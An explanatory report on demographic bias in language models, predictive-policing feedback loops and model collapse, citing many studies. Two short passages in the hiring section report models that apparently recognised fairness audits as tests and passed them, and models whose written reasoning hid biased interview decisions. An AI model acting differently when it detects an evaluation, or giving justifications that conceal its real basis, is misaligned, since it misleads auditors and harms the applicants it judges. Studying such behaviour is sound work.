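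Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare two people than when they rate each person separately. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, but grew when the two versions appeared together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters because recruiters generally rank candidates against each other. Contrary to the 2024 results, naming the dialect in the side-by-side prompt often increased the bias, which suggests that post-training against open prejudice is inconsistent. The researchers then trained one model to score both versions of a tweet equally, which narrowed the gap on some traits and widened it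 on others.

### Names on résumés

Tests with names produce different results. Economists have long measured discrimination by sending employers matching applications under different names, and researchers now test language models the same way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

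The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that whole generation, but the later results fit Törnberg's. All 19 models that marked down the dialect also rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by about 3 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected for names because bias based on names is the easiest form of racial bias to audit. If so, the bias reversed because they overcorrected, whereas in the police-search example the earlier officer's prejudice itself produced the favourable predictions.

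A model's bias can also depend on the setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took models that showed little bias in simple hiring tests and added realistic details to the prompts, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts warned against bias. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias. Removing candidates' names may not prevent it, because the models could also infer race from a college affiliation.

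*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite gender bias in salary estimates. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. Every model's estimates were on average 1 to 3% higher for the male versions. Part of that difference came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions used the same descriptions, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. A model could therefore invite more women than men to interview and still suggest paying the women less.

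Some recent models may do well on these tests partly because the tests are obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When the candidates differed only in their names, the models always ranked them equal. Asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as a test. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups found a reliable difference. The hiring data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier work on charitable aid, but the lending and triage data could not. A candidate's place in the list affected the ranking at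 least as much as any demographic trait did.

The evidence of bias based on names varies greatly with the model and the task, and the newest models may have little bias left in simple hiring decisions. The evidence on dialect shows bias more consistently. An employer whose vendor has passed a name-based audit has learned little about how the system would treat an applicant's cover letter or social media posts.

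### Models that have read only old books

Some researchers now train models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several, including TimeCapsuleLLM, which uses London texts from 1800 to 1875, and Ranke-4B, a family from late 2025 with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. One of the largest is Talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Its training text includes newspapers, patents and case law from before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

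Language models trained only on historical text are the clearest case of learning from outdated text. The Ranke-4B team warns that its models reproduce the racism, antisemitism, misogyny and imperialism in their sources, and considers this useful for historians. Systematic measurements of the moral views these models express are scarce. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested their model, TypewriterLM, on 2,344 events, but the test measures historical knowledge and leakage of later information, not moral views. They also had to restrict post-training to the vocabulary of historical documents, because modern example answers could have introduced modern knowledge.

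Even old text contains disagreement. The training data of a model with a 1913 cutoff could include Frederick Douglass's attacks on slavery and John Stuart Mill's on the subjection of women. But it would include nothing that people argued or discovered later, and the older arguments would appear in the proportions in which publishers printed them and libraries kept them.

*ProgressGym* (2024), by Qiu and colleagues, studies moral change using 18 models trained on text from the 13th to the 21st century, which stand in for people of each period. A second system has to align itself with these models. In the "follow" task, it receives information about each century's preferences in turn and has to adapt to them. In the "predict" task, it has to anticipate the values of a century it hasn't yet seen. A third task covers the feedback loop in which people's values and a model's influence each other.

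Suppose approval of some punishment falls from 80% in one century to 60% in the next and 40% in the third. A system that follows changing views well will move to 40% once it has data from the third century, while one that predicts them well will forecast 40% from the first two centuries, for instance by continuing the trend. Either would improve on a model frozen at 80%. But extrapolation works equally well on a spreading prejudice, so accurate prediction would not show that a system can tell moral progress from decline.

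The stand-ins are also imperfect because the researchers made them by further training Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that readers could still tell a modern model's imitations from authentic passages, even after the model had been tuned on roughly 200 passages from the period. It concluded that only a model trained from scratch on period text is guaranteed to be free of anachronism.

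### Modern text also contains the criticism

Ordinary language models are trained on later condemnations of old practices as well as the original defences. Web-scale training data includes histories of slavery, court opinions overruling earlier ones, and criticism of present-day law. A model trained on this text can continue a segregationist's speech and also explain why segregation was unjust. This is a serious objection to the idea that a model that learns from the past must repeat it.

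Recent work on base models, which have had no post-training, partly supports the objection. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested whether such models already contain moral knowledge that ordinary prompts miss. Their method provisionally labels a set of moral claims "true" or "false", then revises the labels until the base model can predict each one well from the others and no two contradict each other. The final labels, produced without any human labels, matched people's recorded judgements in at least 81% of cases for all four models tested. One of the four had scored little better than chance when simply asked.

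The same researchers tested models on 8,094 statements about human rights, each combining a right with one of 213 social groups. The base models gave the wrong answer for 12% of them on average, chatbots for 10%, and the new method for 4%. All of them did better on claims that a group *should* have a right than on claims that it *has* one. Alizadeh and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. It may also mean that some of the errors were accurate descriptions. For example, saying that people from North Korea lack freedom of movement is not necessarily prejudice against them.

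*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) already corresponded to distinct patterns of internal activity in all seven base models it examined. Post-training strengthened some of these patterns and weakened others, in ways that varied between developers, but didn't create them. However, a model can distinguish a passage about obedience from one about fairness without endorsing either.

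Together, these findings make it unlikely that base models merely repeat the prejudices of the past, but they do not show that a model can avoid the prejudices of its own time. Present-day annotators supplied the test answers, so a high score means agreement with current opinion. A model trained and tested the same way in 1850 could have scored well by agreeing with the opinion of that time.

### What a snapshot fixes and what post-training narrows

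A training snapshot fixes which texts a model learns from and how common each view is among them. If a norm changes after the cutoff, the model's parameters don't reflect the change until a developer retrains it, though a user can supply newer documents in the prompt. Post-training, rather than the snapshot, largely determines which of the views in the text the model expresses by default, and the prompt can change that.

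Post-training can turn a slight preference among raters into near-unanimity. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard result for training that rewards some answers while penalising departures from the base model. At the optimum,

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Take two answers that the base model finds equally likely, and suppose that one earns a reward 0.1 higher than the other. With β = 10, its probability rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 50, it rises to over 99%, although the raters' opinions haven't changed.

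Dierking and colleagues tested the effect by training three models towards one side of six cultural contrasts, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon gave the trained side's answer to nearly every neutral question, including questions on topics not covered in training. With more training, they also got worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when prompted to do so. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial developers combine many objectives, so the results show what post-training can do but not how strong the effect is in commercial chatbots.

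Commercial models show signs of a common outlook, whatever its cause. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit. All three tended to favour exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection. Such a preference could contribute to stagnation, even though it isn't prejudice against a group and many people share it. New norms often start as minority views, and they may spread less if millions of people take advice from a few models that lean the same way.

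The narrowing seems partly reversible. When Dierking and colleagues' models failed to follow the opposing view, they usually also failed to identify which answer expressed it. Further training only on identifying that answer restored much of their ability to adopt the view on request and left their default answers mostly unchanged.

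## Why new data often fails to correct the model

Retraining a model on newer cases works well to correct a prejudice it copied from old records when the outcomes of those cases are recorded regardless of what the model predicted. A weather service records rain whether or not it forecast any, so its mistakes show up in its data. But a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its data doesn't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

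Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 60%. Because of prejudice in its old records, its model puts the chance at 50% for a group of applicants who would repay 80% of the time. The lender refuses them all, so it gets no new data on them, and retraining produces the same 50%. Suppose the model also overestimates another group's chance of repaying, at 80% instead of 50%. The lender approves these applicants, half of them default, and retraining brings the estimate down. New data therefore corrects mistakes in a group's favour but not mistakes against it. This could happen even to a lender with no prejudice, if its first estimates were by chance too high for some groups and too low for others.

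With one-sided feedback, the model's owner learns outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision selected. These selective labels recur each time the owner retrains the model. A lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, just as employers never see how rejected candidates would have performed. A lender usually refuses only some members of a group, so it does learn something from those it accepts. But they had to pass a harder test, so their repayments may be a poor guide to the people it refused, as in the cases of bias reversal. The lender could approve a few doubtful applicants as an experiment, but it would lose money on those who defaulted.

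A further complication in policing is that crime forecasts based on counts of recorded incidents make no allowance for how long officers spent looking. If a police force doubles its patrols in a district and finds twice as many offences there, the district will appear to have twice as much crime, even if the actual amount has not changed. A lender, by contrast, knows how many loans it made, so it can calculate a repayment rate.

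### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on feedback loops and sorts the loops by what a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Fault in the data that it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People with foreign accents stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Unrepresentative sample |
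| Individual | What people are actually like | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions | Historical bias |
| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Biased measurement |
| Outcome | What happens to the person | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely | Biased measurement |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayments only on the loans it made | Unrepresentative sample |

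One-sided feedback belongs in the last row. Several loops can operate at once, and lending can involve all five. People may also respond strategically. For example, a borrower might open several credit lines to improve a score without becoming better able to repay.

Feedback loops can make bias worse or reduce it. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. In one version, users left if the platform did not recommend a certain item to them, and new users tended to belong to whichever group was larger. The group less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In another version, the platform's data at first understated one group's interest. Each recommendation produced accurate new data on users' clicks, and the error gradually disappeared.

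### Patrols and the Pólya urn

Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) used a Pólya urn, a standard model from probability theory, to study forecasts of where crime will happen.

A police station has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day, the station does the following:

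1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area that matches its colour.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to that area's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the station adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The proportion of red balls is both the station's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer will go to A tomorrow. Ensign and colleagues assume that the station wants to patrol in proportion to crime, so an area with 60% of the crime would get 60% of the patrols.

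Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate, but that past policing has left 8 red balls and 2 black ones. The officer goes to A 80% of the time, so the next ball the station adds will be red with a probability of 80%. The expected proportion of red balls after that addition is

0.8 × 9/11 + 0.2 × 8/11 = 0.8

The average is still 80%, although a correct estimate would be 50%. The same calculation applies to every later addition, so the average stays at 80% however long the station collects data.

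Individual runs drift away from the average because of luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with r red balls and b black ones, the long-run proportion of red varies between runs according to a Beta(r, b) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(r−1) × (1−x)^(b−1). Its mean is r/(r+b), the proportion of red in the initial record. The crime rate does not appear in the formula because it affects only how fast the balls accumulate.

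A long biased record is harder to correct than a short one. If the urn starts with 8 red balls and 2 black, the long-run proportion of red has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around 80%, so some runs will end near the correct figure of 50%. If it starts with 800 and 200, the standard deviation is only 1.3 points, and nearly every run ends close to 80%. If officers instead patrolled an area chosen at random each day, the estimate would converge on 50%.

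Now suppose that the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52.4%. When the station adds a ball, the odds that it is black rather than red are

(black balls × 11%) ÷ (red balls × 10%) = 1.1 × (black balls ÷ red balls)

The new balls therefore tend to include a higher proportion of black than the urn already contains. This is still true after the urn passes 52.4% black, so the proportion keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% with probability 1.

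The urn preserves the bias in the old record only when crime rates are equal. When they differ, it exaggerates a small true difference, and the old record doesn't affect the final result. Even if the urn had started with far more red balls because of prejudice, the officer would eventually patrol only B.

This can take a very long time, though. If we ignore chance, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, with crime rates of 10% and 11%, needs about 35 billion recorded crimes before 90% of its balls are black. With rates this close, a real police force that kept all its records would keep its old bias for as long as it used the system. The system would exaggerate the difference much sooner if crime rates differed more or if it discarded old records.

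### Simulations with Oakland's records

The best-known simulations use police records from Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, then compared this estimate with drug arrests. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

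They then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest vendors of predictive policing software. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each crime temporarily raises the risk of another in the same place:

predicted rate = the place's baseline rate + the sum, over past crimes there, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here θ (theta) sets how many further crimes each crime is likely to trigger, and ω (omega) sets how quickly the extra risk fades. If police had followed the algorithm's forecasts throughout 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac also simulated a feedback loop by adding 20% more crimes to the data wherever the algorithm sent police. The algorithm's forecasts increasingly concentrated on places it had already targeted.

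The first result is good evidence that the algorithm would have copied a bias in the records. The feedback loop depends on the assumption that patrols uncover 20% more crime, an effect nobody had observed. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police turned PredPol down, and The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study used none of the company's actual predictions. Independent tests of such software are rare because vendors have not released their raw data.

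Critics also objected that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests and doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data already included reports that hadn't led to an arrest. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide a separate measure of it. With a crime such as burglary, they would have had no comparable local measure of how far the police records were wrong.

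Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data in their urn model. They compared the area that had the most recorded drug incidents with the runner-up, and then with an area picked at random. Past incidents determined the starting number of balls, and estimated daily drug use determined the crime rates. Each simulation covered 1,000 days. Every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to mimic how PredPol gives less weight to old crimes.

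| | Top area and second area | Top area and random area |
|---|---|---|
| Balls at the start | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Estimated drug incidents per day | 3.69 and 2.82 | 3.69 and 2.36 |
| Top area's share of the starting record | 61.6% | 98.9% |
| Correct share of patrols for the top area | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Long-run share, using only crimes that officers find | 100% | 100% |
| Long-run share, giving residents' reports equal weight | about 60% | about 66% |

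The 100% figures apply to the urn model. When Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols under PredPol's own algorithm 300 times, the allocation varied widely between runs and did not settle on the correct share. The algorithm also failed, but its results were less consistent than the theorem's.

### Why reports from residents help

The last row of the table, which follows from a formula in the paper, shows how much difference residents' reports can make. Residents report crimes in both areas every day, wherever the officer is, so crimes in the area without a patrol still enter the record. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, if reports and discoveries had equal weight, the urn would settle at 53.6% for B, compared with the correct figure of 52.4%.

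The remaining error comes from the crimes that officers discover on patrol. These are still recorded only in the area being patrolled, and B gets slightly more patrols than A. Under the model's assumptions, the error disappears only if the system ignores officers' discoveries or the areas have equal crime rates, in which case there is little point in forecasting where to send patrols.

### Discarding records to repair the loop

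Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes that officers find, in proportion to how often they patrol the area. Suppose that an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each day of patrol in either A or B, and spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer will find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the station keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, it will have about 9 from each, which correctly indicates that the two areas have equal crime rates.

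In the urn, the officer who has found a crime draws a second ball, and the station adds a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. If x is the proportion of red balls, the chances of adding each colour are

red: x × (A's crime rate) × (1 − x)

black: (1 − x) × (B's crime rate) × x

Both contain x × (1 − x), so the ratio between them is the ratio of the crime rates. With this repair, the simulated urns moved towards the correct shares of 56.7% and 61.0%, and the simulated PredPol fluctuated noisily around them. The repair does not adjust residents' reports, because they do not depend on patrols. It is applied to the data before the software receives it, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code.

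This method loses information, since the station in the example throws away 82 of its 100 records. It could instead keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, as statisticians do when a survey has oversampled some groups. Neither method can help with an area that officers never visit, because it has no records to keep or reweight.

### When officers notice some crimes more than others

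The repair assumes that officers find crime in each area at its true rate. Suppose drug crime is equally common in both areas, but people in A deal on the street and people in B deal at home. Officers might find it on 20% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. The repaired urn would then send two-thirds of patrols to A permanently, because the repair corrects for where officers went but not for what they missed there. The same would happen if officers searched people more readily in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when the crime officers discover does not reflect the true crime rate.

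The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) simulated such cases in *Bias in algorithms* (2022), using artificial data. When residents reported nothing, all the patrols could end up in a district with less crime than its neighbour if crime there was easier to see. Residents' reports could also misdirect patrols: when true crime rates were nearly equal but people in one district were more than twice as likely to report a crime, the district with slightly less crime ended up with most of the patrols.

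Reports are therefore a less reliable safeguard than the urn model suggests, and policing can affect them. In an FRA survey, 25% of people who had not reported a burglary said they expected the police to do nothing, and 7% said they did not trust the police. People who thought officers had stopped them because of their ethnicity trusted the police less. If heavy policing discourages people from calling the police, recorded crime in their district could fall even if actual crime does not.

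FRA's simulations also suggest that the choice of algorithm can matter more than the bias in the starting data. In one simulation, two districts had equal crime, but one started with 80% of the patrols. Sending patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept the split at 80/20, which agrees with the average result for the urn. Naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method, sent every patrol to a single district after about 40 weeks. Even when patrols started out evenly divided, random fluctuations led it to do the same, although crime in the two districts was equal. In ten such runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times, after anywhere from 75 weeks to more than 400.

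A second simulation applied an earthquake-style algorithm to 25 neighbourhoods with equal crime, although the old records showed 50% more crime in five of them. After a year, the algorithm predicted even more crime in those five and less elsewhere, and this pattern lasted through the second year. Predictions drifted away from the truth even when the old records were accurate. This helps explain why FRA found that cleaning the historical data was not very effective by itself, while mathematical limits on extreme predictions had some success.

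FRA's simulated feedback loops were strong because FRA assumed that a patrol makes officers five times as likely to detect a crime. The simulation also left out commanders, who in a real police force could reject a map that sent every officer to one district.

### Records from unlawful policing

The simulations assume that the recorded crimes took place. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examines American police forces where this was doubtful. In New York, more than a hundred retired senior officers said in a survey that pressure to reduce crime had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some officers persuaded victims not to file complaints, while others planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. The same record can therefore understate serious crime in a district and overstate minor crime.

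Richardson and colleagues found 13 places that had used or developed predictive policing during a period in which government investigations or court settlements documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from that period was available to train or inform the software. Police forces and vendors disclosed little about what went into the systems, so it is unclear whether all nine used that data.

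The evidence is strongest for Chicago. A federal investigation covering 2011 to 2016 found that the city's police used unconstitutional force and that their unlawful conduct fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. From 2012, the police used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Data released in 2017 covered 398,684 people. Most of the factors in the ranking came from arrests rather than convictions, so someone arrested without good reason could get a higher score and attract more police attention.

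Court-ordered reforms usually aim to change how officers behave. Richardson and colleagues found that these reforms did little or nothing to address the records that the old behaviour had produced. A police force could therefore stop making unlawful arrests and still rely on its earlier ones to decide whom to watch. The problem would soon pass if the software used only the last six months of crime records, but it could last for decades if the software counted a person's arrests over a lifetime.

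Some vendors try to avoid the problem by leaving arrests out of their data. The makers of HunchLab, a system that forecasts where crime will occur, preferred the public's calls for minor offences because these did not reflect officers' choices. Richardson and colleagues reply that callers can be prejudiced too. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, and a review by the US National Academies treated racial bias in calls to the police as an open question.

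### The Los Angeles field experiment

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides some of the few data from actual patrols. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result, but the experiment was randomised. It ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. In each division, an algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, in random order. In the Southwest division, for example, each chose them on 117 days. Officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had chosen the boxes on their map.

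The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. The arrest rate per crime was about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

These results are evidence against the fear that an algorithm's map would immediately lead officers to arrest more Black and Latino people. They do not show that the arrests were fair, because the comparison was with human analysts, whose own choices may have been biased. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell from their study whether arrests in general were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

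The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. Each division alternated between the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps, so crimes that officers found on the algorithm's days entered records that the analysts could consult later. If those records had gradually become more skewed, both kinds of map could have changed together, and comparing them would have revealed little of the change.

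The finding does not contradict the urn model, either. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using data that came mostly from the public's reports. The urn model predicts a weak loop in such a case. Brantingham and colleagues are more pessimistic about systems that use arrests, personal information or offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

Los Angeles also provides evidence that patrols can prevent crime, an effect the urn leaves out. At the average amount of patrol time, reported crime was 7.4% lower on days when officers followed the algorithm and 3.5% lower when they followed the analysts' maps, though the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols deter burglars, a heavily patrolled area will produce fewer reports and its predicted risk will fall, which would work against the runaway loop. Deterrence is much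 less likely to have this effect for drug possession, because officers find it mainly by looking for it.

### Predictive policing in 2026

Police forces still use predictive software, and the evidence for it is still mixed. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published by the R Street Institute in July 2026, is cautiously favourable about forecasting where crime will occur. The think tank regards the most transparent versions as an extension of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers in the few places where crime clusters and is supported by strong evidence. It considers the results of other applications more mixed.

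Some newer American programmes select individual drivers. Laperruque's *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026) describes a US Border Patrol system that searches data from licence plate readers for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags cars for officers to stop. According to Techdirt, which relayed an investigation by 404 Media in September 2026, Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over people not suspected of any specific crime. If the agency retrained such a system on the results of its stops, the feedback would be severely one-sided, because the new data would cover only the cars the system had flagged.

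The British government is expanding police use of AI, investing £115 million over three years and setting up a national centre, Police.AI, to build and test models, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. The Spectator Australia's *The police won't be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026) reports that the plans include a £4 million map of crime hotspots in England and Wales by 2030, and using predictive analytics to identify the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls. The map's risk of a runaway loop will depend largely on whether it counts crimes that the public reports or crimes that officers find. Siân Berry, a Green MP, has proposed banning predictive policing altogether. She told the House of Commons that such systems will always rely on flawed data, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*.

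## When a system's output becomes its training data

Predictive policing software shapes its future data indirectly, by influencing where officers go. A model that writes text or labels pictures can do so directly, because its output can end up in the training data for a later model. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, as when they generate synthetic data. It can also happen by accident, when they collect text from the web, which now contains a lot of machine writing. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) mentions that Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation model because they worried that it would learn from its own translations.

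People may also pick up a model's bias and repeat it in their own words, and what they write can become later training data. Filtering out machine-written text would not stop this, because people wrote the text.

### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of models over several generations when each learns from the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, when models lose rare kinds of content, from a late stage, when their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Rare content disappears first because a finite sample can miss it. Suppose that one document in 1,000 expresses some minority view, and that each generation learns from 1,000 documents written by the last. Even if every model copied the proportions in its training data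 perfectly, the first sample would have a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no such document, in which case no later generation could recover the view. If this continued without new human data, every document would eventually be the same.

Keeping even a small share of human-written data can greatly reduce the harm from training a model on its own output. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on its own continuations of Wikipedia text and measured its *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it in each round.

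Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse. They argue that many of the best-known results rest on an unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their old data after each round. But they take the loss of rare data seriously, and note that it could particularly affect marginalised groups. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that some kinds of model can collapse even when developers keep the old data.

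### How fresh human data limits the drift

A model could become more biased with each round of retraining even if its outputs stayed just as varied. Taori and Hashimoto worked out when this happens, using the example of a model that tags photographs. Some users tag their photographs by hand, others accept the model's tags, and the developer later retrains the model on both.

Suppose that two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, and that nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most probable tag will label every woman a nurse. These tags then enter the next training set and make it more skewed. A model that picks tags at random in proportion to their probabilities will label two-thirds of the women as nurses. It will still mislabel many individual women, but it won't make the dataset more biased.

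Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* if the bias in the model's output stays within a small margin δ (delta) of the bias in its training data, whatever that bias is. This differs from calibration in the usual sense because it concerns the output as a whole. A model trained this way can still be very biased if its training data is.

Suppose that in each round people label m new examples and the latest model labels k. Let B be the model's bias over and above that of the original human data. Once the system has settled, the model has supplied a share k/(m + k) of the training data, so the data has extra bias of B × k/(m + k). The next model can add at most δ to this, so

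B ≤ B × k/(m + k) + δ

which rearranges to

B ≤ δ × (m + k)/m

Taori and Hashimoto prove that this limit holds in every round, as long as δ does not grow with the dataset. If δ is 2 percentage points, the drift cannot exceed 4 points when people label half of the new data or 10 points when they label a fifth, but there is no limit when they label none.

The theorem assumes that people keep labelling exactly as they did at the start. Fresh human data therefore keeps the model's bias near people's original level but doesn't remove it. If the model changes people's judgements, the limit no longer applies.

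Experiments with images showed how much δ matters. In a collection where half the pictures were of dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds, even when the model supplied 80% of the new labels. The labels drifted much more in a collection showing people doing everyday activities. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities such as cooking, where about 70% of people in the data were labelled female. The first model labelled people as female 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. In activities where men predominated, the share of people labelled male rose.

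The way a language model picks its words also affects how much the loop changes its output. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled words in proportion to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the theoretical limit based on an estimate of δ from the first model. Toxic language stayed at 14.5% of outputs with sampling and fell to 11.5% with the search, because the first model was already less toxic than its training data. A loop can therefore also exaggerate a harmless difference between a model and its data.

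Sampling should make a chatbot's output safer as training data, but post-training can undo this advantage. Dierking and colleagues showed that post-training can make one answer nearly certain. Sampling from such a model gives almost the same result as always taking the top answer.

### Growing bias in synthetic biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether a language model becomes more biased when it learns from its own writing. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

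In the *recursive* version, the same model continued training in every round. In the *iterative* version, each round's text trained a fresh copy of an earlier model, so changes to the parameters did not build up. The model also generated text in one of two ways. With "seeded" generation, it completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, so nearly half of the text was human-written. With "few-shot" generation, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

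The bias test used human-written biographies that the model had not seen in training. For each one, the model chose between the person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The equal-opportunity gap for a profession is here the difference between men and women in how often the model chose correctly. The overall measure is the square root of the average of the 28 squared gaps, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. The table compares the two recursive runs with a control model that kept training on the human biographies. MMLU tests general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

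| Round | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text only: gap | Human text only: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 | 12.57 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 | 11.31 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 | 12.44 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
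| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 | – | – |

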